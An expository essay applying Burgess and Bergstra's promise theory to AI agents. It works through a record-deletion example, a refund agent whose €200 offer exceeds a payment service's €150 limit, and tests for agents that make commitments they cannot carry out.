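# Modeling AI agent commitments when each party can promise only its own conduct

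## Promise theory and its central rule

Promise theory is a method for describing systems of independent parts, such as people, companies, machines and programs. The modeler writes down what each part announces about its own behavior, then works out what the parts can achieve together. Suppose a company orders its AI agent to delete one customer record from a supplier's database. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. The order doesn't determine what the agent will do or what the database will accept. The agent may pick the wrong record, or stop to ask which of two customers named Hansen the company means. The database may reject the request because the company's credential only allows reading, or it may hide the record and keep a copy for ninety days.

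Promise theory starts from this gap between an order and its outcome. Burgess (2026) states the central rule in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent other than itself." An agent here is any independent actor. The company can promise to send the order, supply a credential and check the database afterwards, but it cannot promise that the AI agent will choose the right record, much less that the database will erase it.

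### A rule about control

Burgess means the rule as a description of what an independent actor can control, although the word "may" makes it sound like a prohibition. A company is free to tell its customers that its AI agent will never touch their billing data, but saying so has no effect on the agent. If the assurance holds, it is because of things the company did itself, such as withholding the credential for the billing table, and it could have promised those directly.

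The rule makes no ethical or legal claim. In their book *Promise Theory*, Bergstra and Burgess (2019) warn readers not to take it as an argument for decentralization or self-reliance. They want a bare starting point from which to compare centralized and decentralized designs. The law often lets one person's conduct bind another. Under the usual doctrine, as described in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent can bind a principal, the person for whom the agent acts, if the agent has actual authority or if the principal's own words or conduct led a third party to reasonably rely on such authority. A firm can therefore be bound by a contract that its sales representative signed against instructions. A court that rules this way decides who must perform or pay without finding that the firm controlled the representative's decision to sign, which is the only kind of control that concerns promise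 theory.

The rule is an assumption of the model, so no experiment could refute it. In *An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation*, Burgess (2005) gave the underlying idea of autonomy a very strict form: no agent can force another to accept or transmit information, alter its state or otherwise change its behavior. An administrator who kills a running program seems to break this rule. Bergstra and Burgess reply, in effect, that an actor that overpowers another absorbs it, so the modeler should treat the two as one larger actor that can promise for the whole. Applying the rule therefore depends on picking the right independent parts. A script that runs the same three commands every night hardly needs to be modeled as a separate agent, and Burgess accepts that users fully determine components that make no decisions of their own. An AI agent is a better candidate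 because it fills in details that its instructions leave open.

The theory grew out of practical problems with computer networks. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, dates it to 2004 and to CFEngine, software that runs separately on each machine in a data center and keeps that machine's configuration in line with a policy. According to the 2005 paper, managers wrote policies as if every machine would follow one consistent set of rules, which assumes that either an authority can impose the rules or the machines can agree among themselves. Burgess asked readers to imagine privately owned devices moving around a shopping mall. Nobody there can give orders to all of them, so any consistency has to come from voluntary cooperation.

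### Four parties, and the word "agent"

Promise theory uses "agent" far more broadly than AI research does. Burgess includes AI agents, animals, plans and humans, and the examples in *Promise Theory* include an electron, a bus and a can of soup. AI researchers generally reserve the word for systems that choose and carry out actions, and lawyers use it for someone who acts on another's behalf. The word "party" avoids this confusion. It means any independent actor, whether human, organization or software, so an AI agent is one kind of party.

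Four parties recur in any account of an AI agent at work.

- The developer is the organization that trains the language model and supplies it.
- The deployer is the organization that configures the AI agent, gives it tools and credentials, and puts it to use; in the opening case this is the company.
- The AI agent is the software that uses the model to choose actions and carries them out through tools.
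- The target system is the outside service or machine on which the AI agent acts, here the supplier's database.

Burgess divides the same arrangement a little more finely. He defines the AI agent as only the coordinating program and treats the language model's provider, the tools, the owner and the end user as separate parties. In his account, the model returns text and instructions for tools, and the coordinating program decides whether to act on them. This division is useful when something goes wrong because it separates a model's proposal to delete a record from the request that reaches the database.

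Burgess also uses "autonomous" in a weaker sense than usual, to mean only that no outside influence fully determines what a party does. The party need not be intelligent, have free will or work unsupervised for long periods. A database with its own access rules is autonomous in this sense, because the sender of a request cannot dictate the response.

### Promises, impositions, obligations and assessments

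A promise is a party's announced intention about its own behavior. An intention becomes a promise when an audience, called the promise's scope, learns of it. The formal definition in *Promise Theory* adds that the recipient has not yet verified the behavior, so a promise can refer to the past as well as the future. The AI agent's report that it has deleted the record is therefore a promise until the company verifies the deletion.

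The body of a promise, meaning its content, consists of a type, which fixes the subject, and a constraint, which fixes how much of the possible behavior the party is promising. In Burgess's example of a service agreement, the type is database access within some time *q*, and the constraint is that *q* lies between 0 and 10 milliseconds. A supplier that promises only to "handle deletions" has given a type but almost no constraint. Even a tightly constrained promise does not guarantee the behavior. The 2005 paper assumed that parties always keep their promises, to keep the first analysis simple, but the later work treats a promise as a best effort that may fail for reasons outside anyone's control.

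A database can make a promise without being intelligent, because the theory needs only some sign from which others form expectations. Bergstra and Burgess give the example of an electrical resistor, whose colored bands indicate its resistance to within 5 percent. Their earlier paper, *A static Theory of Promises* (2008), proposed imagining an intelligent agent that promises on behalf of an object without intelligence, and left the details for later. That proposal fits poorly with the central rule that each party can promise only its own conduct. For a target system, the practical answer is fairly simple. The supplier that runs the database publishes its documentation and sets its access rules, so one can treat the supplier and the database as a single party for as long as the supplier actually controls the machine.

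An imposition is an attempt by one party to induce behavior in another that has not promised it. Hints, advice, requests and commands are all impositions, in rising order of strength. In *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, Bergstra and Burgess (2014) try to remove the word's everyday suggestion of unfairness. "Please open that door for me" is an imposition, even though the person asked may be glad to help. Unlike a promise, which its maker can keep, an imposition concerns someone else's behavior, so the party that issues it cannot fulfill it.

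An obligation is a requirement that a named party do something, usually by a deadline, whether or not that party agreed. *Promise Theory* classes it as an imposition with a cost or penalty for non-compliance, and notes that it generally involves three parties: the authority that imposes it, the party that must act, and the party that benefits. For example, a regulator might require the supplier to erase a customer's data within a month. Many writers in philosophy and law hold that a promise creates an obligation to keep it. Bergstra and Burgess reject this view and treat promises as the simpler idea.

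An assessment is a party's own judgment of whether it or another party kept a promise. Every party in the scope of a promise may make one, and the assessments need not agree. In the deletion case, the AI agent may judge the promise kept because the database returned a success message. The company may agree because the record no longer appears in its search results, while an auditor who finds the ninety-day copy judges that the supplier broke its promise. The theory has no privileged observer to settle the disagreement. Assessments need not even rest on observation, since Bergstra and Burgess call them subjective and in principle unconnected to any measurement. This accurately describes how people and programs form opinions about each other, but it makes a record of favorable assessments weak evidence unless the record includes how each assessor checked.

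### Offers, acceptances and their overlap

If no party can promise another's behavior, then no single promise can carry an effect from one party to another. The receiver has to contribute a promise of its own. Promise theory writes the first as an offer, with a plus sign, and the second as an acceptance promise, with a minus sign:

$$A_i \xrightarrow{\;+b_i\;} A_j \qquad\qquad A_j \xrightarrow{\;-b_j\;} A_i$$

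Each arrow starts at the party that makes the promise and ends at the party that receives it. In the first, party $A_i$ promises to provide $b_i$ to party $A_j$. In the second, $A_j$ promises $A_i$ that it will take up $b_j$. For the deletion case the pair reads:

$$\text{AI agent} \xrightarrow{\;+\text{deletion requests}\;} \text{database} \qquad\qquad \text{database} \xrightarrow{\;-\text{deletion requests}\;} \text{AI agent}$$

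The minus sign marks the receiving end, not refusal. A promise to refuse has the body $\neg b$, the deliberate negation of $b$. Bergstra and Burgess point out that making no promise about something is different from promising not to do it. This matters in practice when someone connects an AI agent to an outside service. If the supplier's documentation doesn't mention bulk deletion, the supplier has promised neither to accept a bulk request nor to block one.

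Offer and acceptance seldom match exactly. Burgess takes what passes between the parties to be their intersection:

$$b_\cap = b_i \cap b_j$$

Suppose the AI agent offers deletion requests for records 1 to 500, and the database accepts such requests, under the company's credential, for records 301 to 900. The overlap is records 301 to 500. An order to delete record 120 can produce a well-formed request and still change nothing, because the database never promised to accept it. Record 700 also stays untouched, because the AI agent does not offer that request, although the database would accept it. Rewording the company's order does not widen the set that the database accepts. The receiver thus ultimately determines the outcome, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle and makes the basis of his account of responsibility.

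The overlap is also an upper limit on what can pass between the parties. An effect passes only if both keep their promises, so a request within the overlap will still fail if the database is offline when the request arrives.

An observer's expectations depend on which promises the observer knows about. According to Bergstra and Burgess, someone who has seen only the offer will expect the whole of $b_i$, someone who has seen only the acceptance will expect the whole of $b_j$, and only a party in the scope of both can expect the intersection. A deployer that has read its own AI agent's configuration but not the supplier's access rules has seen only the offer. It will believe that the AI agent can delete records 1 to 500, when the agent can delete only 200 of them.

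Promises have to overlap in meaning as well as in quantity. In the opening case, "delete" meant "erase" to the company and "hide for ninety days" to the supplier, so the two could exchange matching promises and still be disappointed. In Burgess's theory, each party has its own internal language, and the parties can convey intentions only through the part they share. He warns that two AI agents running on the same language model may not understand each other, because each interprets a message in its own context.

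The need for an explicit acceptance is easy to overlook when several promises seem to form a chain. Burgess considers a database that promises a web server its data within 5 milliseconds, and a web server that promises a client its pages within 10 milliseconds. Nothing connects these two promises, because the web server has not promised to use that database, and neither the database nor the client can force it to pass the data on. To connect them, the web server must promise the database that it will accept the data, and make its promise to the client conditional on the data arriving. Burgess acknowledges that this requirement does not follow from logic alone; he adds it as part of what autonomy means. In practice, the rule requires the modeler to write down a dependency that everyone had taken for granted.

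A request and its answer need two pairs of promises. In the first, the AI agent offers the request and the database accepts it. In the second, the database offers a result and the AI agent accepts it. Burgess insists on the second pair because a tool may return a false result, and he holds the AI agent responsible for rejecting it.

### Why a command is an imposition

With a double arrow for an imposition, the company's order looks like this:

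$$\text{company} \overset{+\text{order}}{\Longrightarrow} \text{AI agent}$$

The company's own conduct ends when it sends the order. Everything the order covers, from choosing the record to sending the request to the database, is the AI agent's conduct, and the company cannot perform it by commanding it. A command therefore belongs in the same category as requests and hints, however firmly someone words it. Bergstra and Burgess rank phrases within this category by strength, from "you must immediately" down to "you are advised to".

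An imposition can fail because the receiver may not notice it, may be unable to comply, or may have no reason to. Burgess compares an imposition to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. He also likens the internet protocol TCP, in which two machines set up a connection before any data moves, to a promise, and UDP, in which the sender simply transmits, to an imposition. A demand does not commit the party that makes it, either. In an example from *Promise Theory*, a machine asks for data while its own firewall blocks the delivery. An AI agent can easily end up in that position if one team writes its instructions and another sets its network rules.

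Most commands to computers nevertheless succeed, which promise theory explains by saying that the receiver promised beforehand to follow commands of that sort. Bergstra and Burgess say that impositions are most plausible where the target has already promised to receive and carry out a sufficiently large class of them. Burgess makes the same assumption in the August 2026 paper's model of an AI agent, whose tools have all promised to serve requests on demand, subject to access controls. The supplier's database carries out a valid deletion request because someone at the supplier set it up to do so, perhaps years earlier, though users, who see the command and the result, tend to forget the setup.

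An imposition seeks behavior that the receiver has not promised, so a command can still be an imposition when the receiver has agreed only to follow commands in general. An example from Bergstra and Burgess shows why, although they do not use it to make this point. A ship promises to accept steering but does not promise any particular course, so each turn of the wheel imposes something new. If the ship had accepted a single course in advance, the pilot would only be choosing an option already on offer. An AI agent's position resembles that of the ship that has promised no particular course. The developer has trained the model to follow instructions in general, but no one has agreed in advance to the deployer's order to delete a given record.

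Such a standing acceptance has limits, and a useful description of it says which commands the receiver will follow and from whom. Bergstra and Burgess mention a router that promises to accept packets from a list of authorized addresses, and an AI agent needs a similar restriction. If it follows instructions in any text it reads, a sentence planted in a supplier's web page has the same authority as an order from the deployer.

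*Promise Theory* defines one party's authority over others by their promises to accept its policy. Bergstra and Burgess acknowledge that force also plays a part, since a manager who controls wages has leverage and a conqueror can absorb the conquered. A deployer has similar leverage over an AI agent because it can shut the agent down or cancel its credential. These are the deployer's own acts, so it can promise them to a customer. For example, it can promise to cancel the credential within a minute of an alarm. Such acts limit the damage an AI agent can do, but they do not make it choose the right record.

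Bergstra and Burgess hold that a party can always withdraw a promise to obey. An AI agent's obedience may also change because of a third party, since a developer that updates the model can alter which orders the agent follows even when the deployer's instructions stay the same.

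## Listing the parties and writing down what each one promises

Suppose a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. The agent answers customers in a chat window, looks up their purchases and sends refund orders to an outside payment service, which moves the money. The agent promises customers refunds of up to €200 within 24 hours, but the payment service promises to accept refund orders only up to €150. This kind of mismatch can easily arise because the people who write the text customers see may not be the people who signed the contract with the payment service.

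Promise theory gives the retailer a way to find the mismatch on paper before a customer runs into it. *Promise Theory* tells the modeler to identify the parties, establish which promises each one makes, allow for promises that fail, remove conflicts, and assess the outcomes. With an AI agent, most of the work lies in establishing the promises, so it helps to divide that work further:

1. List the parties that can act independently.
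2. Choose how finely to divide them.
3. Write down each promise: who makes it, to whom, what it covers, how much, by when, on what condition and with what evidence.
4. Pair every offer with an acceptance.
5. Look for gaps, meaning results that somebody expects but that the promises would not produce even if every party kept its own.

### Finding the parties

*Promise Theory* counts as a party any part of a system that can change or act independently, and having different information or a different perspective is enough to make a part independent. The refund case therefore has five parties: the developer of the language model, the retailer as deployer, the refund agent, the payment service as target system, and the customer. The book also warns modelers not to confuse intentions with actions or messages. A refund order is a message and "the refund process" is a series of actions, so neither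 belongs on the list.

The modeler may draw a party's boundary anywhere. In the book's example, a car can be one vehicle or a collection of parts that work together. A sensible rule is to separate parts that different people control or that have different information, and to merge parts that one owner can change together. The tool that looks up purchases runs on the retailer's servers, so it can count as part of the retailer. The retailer's finance department is a harder case, because if it negotiated the €150 limit and never told the team that runs the chat window, merging the two in the model will hide the cause of the problem.

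Dividing a party into smaller ones adds promises to write down. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess works out the promises needed to assure a delivery from a server to a client through one intermediary. Even in his shorthand, there are eight among the three parties, and the number grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. He accepts that people often choose to trust a supplier because checking everything would take too much effort. It makes sense for the retailer to divide the parties finely along the path the money takes and coarsely elsewhere.

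### The wrapper, the model and the tools

For the AI agent itself, Burgess has already separated the coordinating program, which he calls a wrapper, from the language model and the tools. His August 2026 paper also describes how messages pass between them. A €120 refund for a broken kettle would go like this:

1. The wrapper tells the model, in ordinary language, what its job is and which tools it can use. The model's provider accepts such tasks on condition of payment.
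2. The customer asks for a refund. The wrapper accepts the request and gathers the context, such as the purchase number and the date of delivery.
3. The wrapper sends the request and the context to the model.
4. The model returns text, which may include an instruction to use a tool, in this case to refund €120. The wrapper decides whether to follow it.
5. The wrapper sends a refund order to the payment service, which checks it against its access controls.
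6. The payment service returns a result. The wrapper accepts or rejects the result, updates its picture of the situation and may answer the customer.
7. The wrapper sends the outcome back to the model, which may propose another step, and the loop continues.

Burgess assumes that the model keeps no memory of earlier exchanges, so the wrapper has to resend everything relevant each time. If it leaves out the refund it has already made for the kettle, the model may propose a second one. *Promise Theory* discusses a similar problem with people who repeat a promise to pay €100. According to the book, repeating a promise adds nothing, so they keep it by paying €100 once, and anyone who intends two payments must label them as different promises. The refund agent should therefore attach the purchase number to every order, and the payment service should treat a repeated order for the same purchase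 as the same order.

The wrapper or the payment service can stop any refund amount the model proposes, so the developer cannot promise that money will or will not reach a customer. It can promise to answer requests, to keep a particular version of the model available, and to announce changes.

### Party or instrument?

Burgess gives some support both to listing the refund agent as a party and to leaving it out as only the retailer's instrument, like a cash register. He describes an AI agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer, and finds it natural to place such programs downstream of the people who create or operate them. But he also notes that an advanced agent may depend on parts from many authors and vendors, and suggests that at some point it becomes easier to regard it as a new and independent individual.

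Treating the agent as a separate party matters because an instrument makes no promises of its own. If the retailer and the agent form one party, "we refund up to €200" is a single promise, and the model leaves out the question of whether the agent will follow the retailer's instructions. Leaving it out is fine for a cash register, but when a language model chooses the refund amount, that question is the one the retailer most needs to examine.

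It is better to treat the AI agent as a party whenever the model's output can change what happens to someone else. If the wrapper only shows the customer a button and refunds the listed price, the retailer can treat the agent as an instrument instead. This choice does not determine who is legally liable for the agent's mistakes.

Customers will usually see only "the shop", and the retailer can make promises to them as the shop. To do so honestly, it needs a way to keep those promises when the agent fails, such as an employee who can pay by bank transfer, because otherwise it is promising the agent's conduct rather than its own.

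### Promising on behalf of someone or something else

The 2008 proposal to let an intelligent agent promise on behalf of an object is hard to reconcile with the rule that each party can promise only its own conduct. In the refund case, only the payment service's software would need someone else to promise for it. The refund agent would make its own promises, because Bergstra and Burgess apply their definitions directly to humans and intelligent artificial agents.

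A year earlier, Bergstra, Bethke and Burgess (2007), in *A process algebra based framework for promise theory*, had given promises about another party's conduct a notation:

$$a[c] \xrightarrow{\;x\;} b[d]$$

This means that *a* promises *b* that *c* will do *x* for *d*. In the refund case, the retailer might promise a consumer association that the refund agent will pay the customer. The agent acquires a promise of its own only if it has separately promised to comply with the retailer. The paper writes this compliance promise as γ:

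$$a[c] \xrightarrow{\;x\;} b[d], \quad c \xrightarrow{\;\gamma\;} a \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; c \xrightarrow{\;x\;} d$$

The agent, not the retailer, has to make the compliance promise. Bergstra and colleagues call promises about third parties unhelpful in the design of distributed systems. They advise designers to translate such promises into small protocols of voluntary promises, which they say is usually possible.

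*Promise Theory* states as a theorem that modelers can always replace promises about others with ordinary promises and impositions, and that the resulting assurances are the same. In the retailer's case, the replacement is a promise to impose on the agent by asking it to act as if the agent had made the promise itself. If the agent is an independent party, "our agent will refund you" therefore gives the customer no more assurance than "we will tell our agent to refund you".

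For objects, an example in the 2008 paper suggests a workable reading, although Bergstra and Burgess use it for a different purpose. A provider ships a machine together with promises about its running time and energy consumption. If the machine disappoints, its users can lower their trust in the provider without finding out how the provider arrived at its figures. Strictly, the provider can promise that it built the machine to a certain design, that it ran certain tests, and that it will replace a machine that falls short, but it cannot promise what the machine will do after leaving the factory.

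The same reading works for a language model. A developer that advertises "our model follows the deployer's instructions" is describing the model's behavior. The developer's own promises concern how it trains the model, which test results it publishes and how it responds to reports of failure. A deployer should write down those promises, because they are the ones the developer can keep by its own efforts.

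### What a written promise contains

In their 2014 paper, Bergstra and Burgess begin with a short form that names the promiser, the promisee, the type and the body. They then add the scope, the time of issue and the period in which the promiser is to keep the promise. Their list has no entry for evidence. It is worth adding one, since an assessment in promise theory need not rest on any observation. Written out in full, the refund agent's promise might read:

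- **Who:** the refund agent.
- **To whom:** the customer who made the purchase.
- **What:** a refund to the card that the customer used.
- **How much:** the full price, for purchases that cost up to €200.
- **By when:** within 24 hours of the request.
- **On what condition:** the payment service carries out the refund order.
- **With what evidence:** the payment service's transaction number.

*Promise Theory* calls a promise exact if it leaves no freedom in the outcome, and inexact otherwise. A promise to refund "up to €200" is inexact in an unhelpful way, because the agent could keep it by refunding €5. A promise to refund "the full price, for purchases that cost up to €200" specifies the amount for each purchase.

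A limit also needs a unit, such as a refund order or a purchase. If the payment service's €150 limit applies to each refund order, the agent could send a €180 refund as two orders of €90. That could be a solution or an evasion, depending on why the payment service set the limit. In this example the limit applies to each purchase, so splitting the refund does not help.

Writing down a promise does not create it. *Promise Theory* uses the term "proposal" for a written promise that no party has adopted yet. If the retailer's model contains the line "the payment service accepts refunds up to €200", that line is at best a proposal until the payment service announces it. Every line about another party should therefore cite where that party made the promise, such as its documentation or a signed contract.

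### The promises in the refund case

The table lists the main promises that lead from a customer's request to the payment. A plus sign marks an offer and a minus sign an acceptance. The last column uses a €180 refund request as an example.

| From and to | Promise | Condition | Evidence | A €180 refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to refund agent | + Answer each request with text or a proposed tool call | The retailer has paid its bill | The reply | The model may propose it |
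| Refund agent to developer | − Take replies as proposals to check | None | Log of replies and decisions | The wrapper may approve it |
| Retailer to refund agent | + Supply instructions, purchase records and a payment credential | None | Configuration record | The instructions permit it |
| Refund agent to retailer | − Use the instructions, records and credential | None | Log of tool calls | The agent follows the instructions |
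| Refund agent to customer | + Refund the full price of purchases up to €200 within 24 hours | The payment service carries out the order | Transaction number | The customer expects it |
| Refund agent to payment service | + Send refund orders up to €200 within 2 hours of the request | The purchase qualifies for a refund | Log of orders | The agent sends the order |
| Payment service to refund agent | − Accept refund orders up to €150 per purchase | The credential is valid | Acceptance notice or error message | The payment service refuses the order |
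| Payment service to refund agent | + Send the money within 20 hours of accepting an order | The retailer's balance covers it | Transaction number | No money moves |
| Refund agent to payment service | − Accept the reported result | The result matches the order | Log of results | The agent receives an error message |

The agent offers refund orders up to €200 and the payment service accepts them up to €150. With *r* as the amount in euros, only the overlap can pass:

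$$\{r : 0 < r \le 200\} \cap \{r : 0 < r \le 150\} = \{r : 0 < r \le 150\}$$

No party's promise guarantees that the €180 refund will be paid. The payment service breaks no promise by refusing the order, since it never offered to accept one of that size. The developer kept its promise to deliver replies. The retailer supplied the instructions and the credential but has not promised to pay by another route. The refund agent promised the customer the money, but on a condition that no party has promised to meet.

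As in the deletion case, only someone who has seen both the offer and the acceptance will notice that they differ. Everything the customer can read in the chat window is consistent with a refund of €180.

The exchange with the customer also needs acceptances. Burgess models a person's request to a machine as an imposition, which the machine accepts only as far as its policy allows, so its response is conditional on both the request and the policy. The customer has to accept the refund, which in practice means keeping the card account open.

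### Conditional promises in full

The refund agent cannot move money itself, so its promise to the customer depends on the payment service. Promise theory writes the condition after a vertical bar. If *b* is the refund and *c* is the execution of the refund order, the agent's offer is:

$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+b\,|\,c\;} \text{customer}$$

According to Burgess (2026), in *Quantitative Promise Theory*, an offer of this kind is "not yet a promise", because it gives the customer no information about the condition. Three more promises complete it:

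$$\text{payment service} \xrightarrow{\;+c\;} \text{agent}$$

$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;-c\;} \text{payment service}$$

$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;-c\;} \text{customer}$$

The payment service promises the agent that it will execute the order, and the agent promises the payment service that it will use this help. The agent also tells the customer that it relies on such help. A sentence like "we pay refunds through an outside payment service" is enough, and it doesn't need to name the service.

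That announcement is easy to leave out, but without it, a customer who reads "we will refund you if the payment goes through" cannot tell whether the agent has arranged for anyone to make the payment. *Promise Theory* treats "I promise X if I can" as an evasion, and in effect an empty promise, because it leaves the condition unresolved.

Once the condition has support, the customer can read the conditional promise almost as a plain one. The exact rule depends on who supplies the condition. If the agent could execute the payment itself and promised to do so, its two promises would be fully equivalent to an unconditional promise:

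$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+b\,|\,c\;} \text{customer}, \quad \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+c\;} \text{customer} \;\;\equiv\;\; \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+b\;} \text{customer}$$

If another party supplies the condition, the result is only similar:

$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+b\,|\,c\;} \text{customer}, \quad \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;-c\;} \text{customer} \;\;\sim\;\; \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+b\;} \text{customer}$$

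Burgess stresses that neither form guarantees the outcome, and that help from another party may add uncertainty. The agent still makes the promise to the customer, because the customer may not know who the assistant is.

In this short form, the rule for outside help contains only the two promises that reach the customer, so it can mislead a modeler who applies it too quickly. Applied to the €180 refund, it would turn the agent's conditional offer into something close to a plain promise, and the diagram would no longer show that the payment service's promise is missing. The fuller version in *Promise Theory* keeps the assistant's promise on both sides of the formula, so the modeler has to check that the payment service promised to execute an order of that size. It promised to do so for €120 but not for €180.

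Deadlines need the same check. Burgess gives bounds on the time that a chain of conditional promises takes, where $\Delta t_i$ is the time for step *i*:

$$\max_i \Delta t_i \;\le\; \Delta t_{\text{chain}} \;\le\; \sum_i \Delta t_i$$

The chain takes at least as long as its slowest step and at most as long as all the steps together, plus the time the receiver needs to notice and assess the result. The refund agent allows itself 2 hours to send an order, and the payment service allows itself 20 hours to send the money. The total of 22 hours is within the 24 the agent promised. If the payment service changed its 20 hours to 23, the total could reach 25, and the agent might miss its deadline even though nobody had changed the agent.

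### Looking for gaps

The modeler can find the €180 problem by comparing each offer with its acceptance, but some gaps, such as over-promising, appear only when looking at several promises together. Burgess gives the example of promising ten parking spaces to twenty cars, which can work if the drivers take turns. Suppose the payment service accepts 500 refund orders a day and a product recall leads 800 customers to ask for refunds on the same morning. Each 24-hour promise looks sound by itself, but the agent cannot keep them all.

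Conditions can also be circular. The agent may promise a refund once it receives the returned goods, while the customer promises to return the goods once the refund arrives. If both stick to their conditions, neither acts. Burgess describes the same problem between a service and its payment, and concludes that one party has to act first, without conditions, and take the risk.

A single party can also make promises that conflict. Suppose the retailer discovers the €150 limit and adds it to the agent's instructions, but the chat window still advertises refunds up to €200. *Promise Theory* treats this as a conflict because a party has promised to follow another's lead on a matter and has also made a different promise of its own about it. A party can in principle always resolve a conflict between its own promises, but the refund agent may never notice this one, so someone at the retailer has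 to correct the text.

Knowing how an orderly exchange of promises would have gone helps to close a gap. In the exchange that Bergstra and colleagues describe, one party makes an offer, the other accepts or declines it, and the first party withdraws the offer if it is declined. In their example, two people each offer a third a lift to a university in Bremen. He cannot travel in two cars, so he accepts one offer and declines the other, and the second driver withdraws the offer. The refund agent never withdrew its offer to customers, which stayed at €200 even though the payment service had made clear that it would not take orders above €150.

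The simplest repair is to lower the offer to €150. The retailer could also ask the payment service for a higher limit, but this is an imposition and changes nothing until the service agrees. Or the retailer could promise that its finance staff will pay refunds between €150 and €200 by bank transfer. The finance staff then become a party in the model, and they have to accept the task.

### Rewriting a requirement as promises

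Suppose the retailer lowers the offer, and a manager writes, "The agent must never exceed its limit." This sentence describes one party's conduct from another's viewpoint, and it doesn't tell anyone what to do. *Promise Theory* recommends turning requirements into promises by the parties concerned. The next step is to determine which party controls which part of the result.

A limit consists largely of promises not to do something. Bergstra and colleagues distinguish promises to provide a service, to use one, not to provide one and not to use one. The manager's sentence needs several of these:

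- The developer promises to keep available the version of the model that the retailer tested, and to give 30 days' notice before it withdraws that version.
- The retailer promises to issue a credential that allows refunds of at most €150 per purchase, to give the agent no other way to pay customers, and to compare refunds with purchases every night.
- The refund agent promises not to send an order that would bring the refunds for a purchase above €150. The wrapper's code makes this check after the model has replied.
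- The payment service promises not to accept such an order under that credential, and to report every refusal to the retailer.

The promises no longer include the word "never", because each is a best effort and any of them can fail. The retailer can now see clearly which failures matter. If the model proposes a refund of €1,500 and the wrapper wrongly passes it on, the payment service will still refuse the order. A customer can receive too much through this credential only if the payment service also fails to keep its promise.

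The retailer's promise to give the agent no other way to pay is just as important but easy to overlook. An agent that can also issue gift vouchers could exceed the limit without sending the payment service any orders. The reports of refused orders also need an acceptance, which is a promise by someone at the retailer to read them. Without it, a wrapper that fails every day will go unnoticed as long as the payment service catches its mistakes.

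### Common errors

A modeler can make a promise on a supplier's behalf without noticing, for example by rewording the refund agent's promise in slightly friendlier terms as "The money will be in your account within 24 hours." The payment service promised only to send the money, and the customer's bank decides when to credit the account. The bank isn't in the table and has promised the retailer nothing. The retailer can either promise that the money will be sent within 24 hours, or add the bank as a party and find out what it has announced about processing times.

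Modelers tend to leave out acceptances because suppliers advertise what they offer, while the limits on what they accept often sit in configuration files and error messages. Past success can hide the omission. The payment service may have let €180 refunds through for years, even though its documentation gave a limit of €150. *Promise Theory* calls this taking a behavior for granted, which means relying on something that nobody promised without considering whether it will continue. The model would show the missing promise even while these refunds succeeded, and they would start to fail once the payment service enforced its limit.

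The most tempting mistake with AI agents is probably to treat a prompt as a guarantee. The retailer can write "never refund more than €150" in the agent's instructions, and the agent may comply nearly every time. Burgess compares a prompt to a "vague bounding constraint on expectations". In his view, whoever writes one is in effect agreeing to accept what the agent is already configured to offer. A longer prompt may cover up some of the ambiguity, but the response remains unpredictable.

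The table lists the prompt under the retailer's promise to supply instructions. The configuration record is good evidence that the retailer gave the instruction, but it is no evidence that the agent will obey it. A quick way to find limits that depend only on a prompt is to cross out every instruction to the model and see what would still stop a €1,500 refund. In the rewritten version, the wrapper's check and the payment service's limit remain.

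## Testing whether an AI agent can keep its promises and does

Suppose an AI agent tells a user, "I'll remind you at nine tomorrow to pay the rent." The deployer can record this promise with its promiser, recipient, content and deadline and still not know whether the reminder will arrive. The agent may have no way to run again at that time, may have a scheduling tool but never use it, or may schedule the reminder but send it at the wrong time.

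A deployer should test for these failures separately because each shows up in different evidence. The agent's tool list shows whether the promise is possible in this deployment. The log of its reply shows whether it took the step the promise depends on. Only its later conduct shows whether it did what it said.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if it concerns an action after the current turn and nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing control back. Many chat assistants run only during a turn, so if one promises a reminder at nine tomorrow, nothing will be running then to send it.

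For the structure of a commitment, they draw on work by the computer scientists Munindar Singh (1999) and Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti (2004). It has six parts:

$$c = \langle x, y, \varphi, \alpha, \rho, \delta \rangle$$

The debtor $x$ owes the creditor $y$ the action $\alpha$ once the condition $\varphi$ holds, within the time window $\delta$, unless $\rho$ releases the debtor. In the rent example, the agent is the debtor and the user is the creditor. The action is sending the reminder, the condition is that the clock reaches nine, the window might be the next five minutes, and the release could be a message from the user that the rent is paid.

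Most of these parts correspond to entries in the refund agent's written promise. The release condition is a useful addition, but the tuple has no place for evidence. The word "owes" implies an obligation, which a promise in promise theory does not create, but this difference does not affect whether an agent can send a reminder.

What an agent can do depends on its tools and on four facts about its runtime: whether it can act after the turn, schedule future actions, remember earlier conversations, and create obligations for other people. A commitment is feasible if some sequence of actions open to the agent carries out $\alpha$ when $\varphi$ holds, within $\delta$. Otherwise it is empty, for one or more of these reasons:

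- Capability failure: nothing the agent has can perform the action, as when an agent without an email tool says, "I'll email you the summary."
- Temporal failure: the action falls at a time when the agent isn't running, and the agent cannot schedule anything.
- Agentive failure: another party has to act, and the agent has no way to delegate to that party.

Whether an agent can keep a commitment depends only on its reply and the deployment's configuration, so a deployer can detect an impossible commitment as soon as the agent makes it.

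### "A colleague will call you back"

This sentence breaks promise theory's central rule, that each party can promise only its own conduct, because the colleague would make the call. Fornara and Colombetti similarly hold that an agent cannot directly commit another agent, and Tang and colleagues base the agentive failure on this view.

An agent that can open a ticket does have something of its own to promise. With $t$ for the ticket and $k$ for the call, the arrangement needs three promises:

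$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+t\;} \text{team} \qquad \text{team} \xrightarrow{\;-t\;} \text{agent} \qquad \text{team} \xrightarrow{\;+k\,|\,t\;} \text{customer}$$

The agent offers the ticket, the colleague's team promises to accept tickets from the agent, and the team promises customers a call if a ticket arrives. The agent can then truthfully say, "I've opened a ticket, and our support team answers tickets within one working day," because it is reporting its own act and a promise the team has already made. If the team has promised nothing, the ticket is only an imposition and may go unread.

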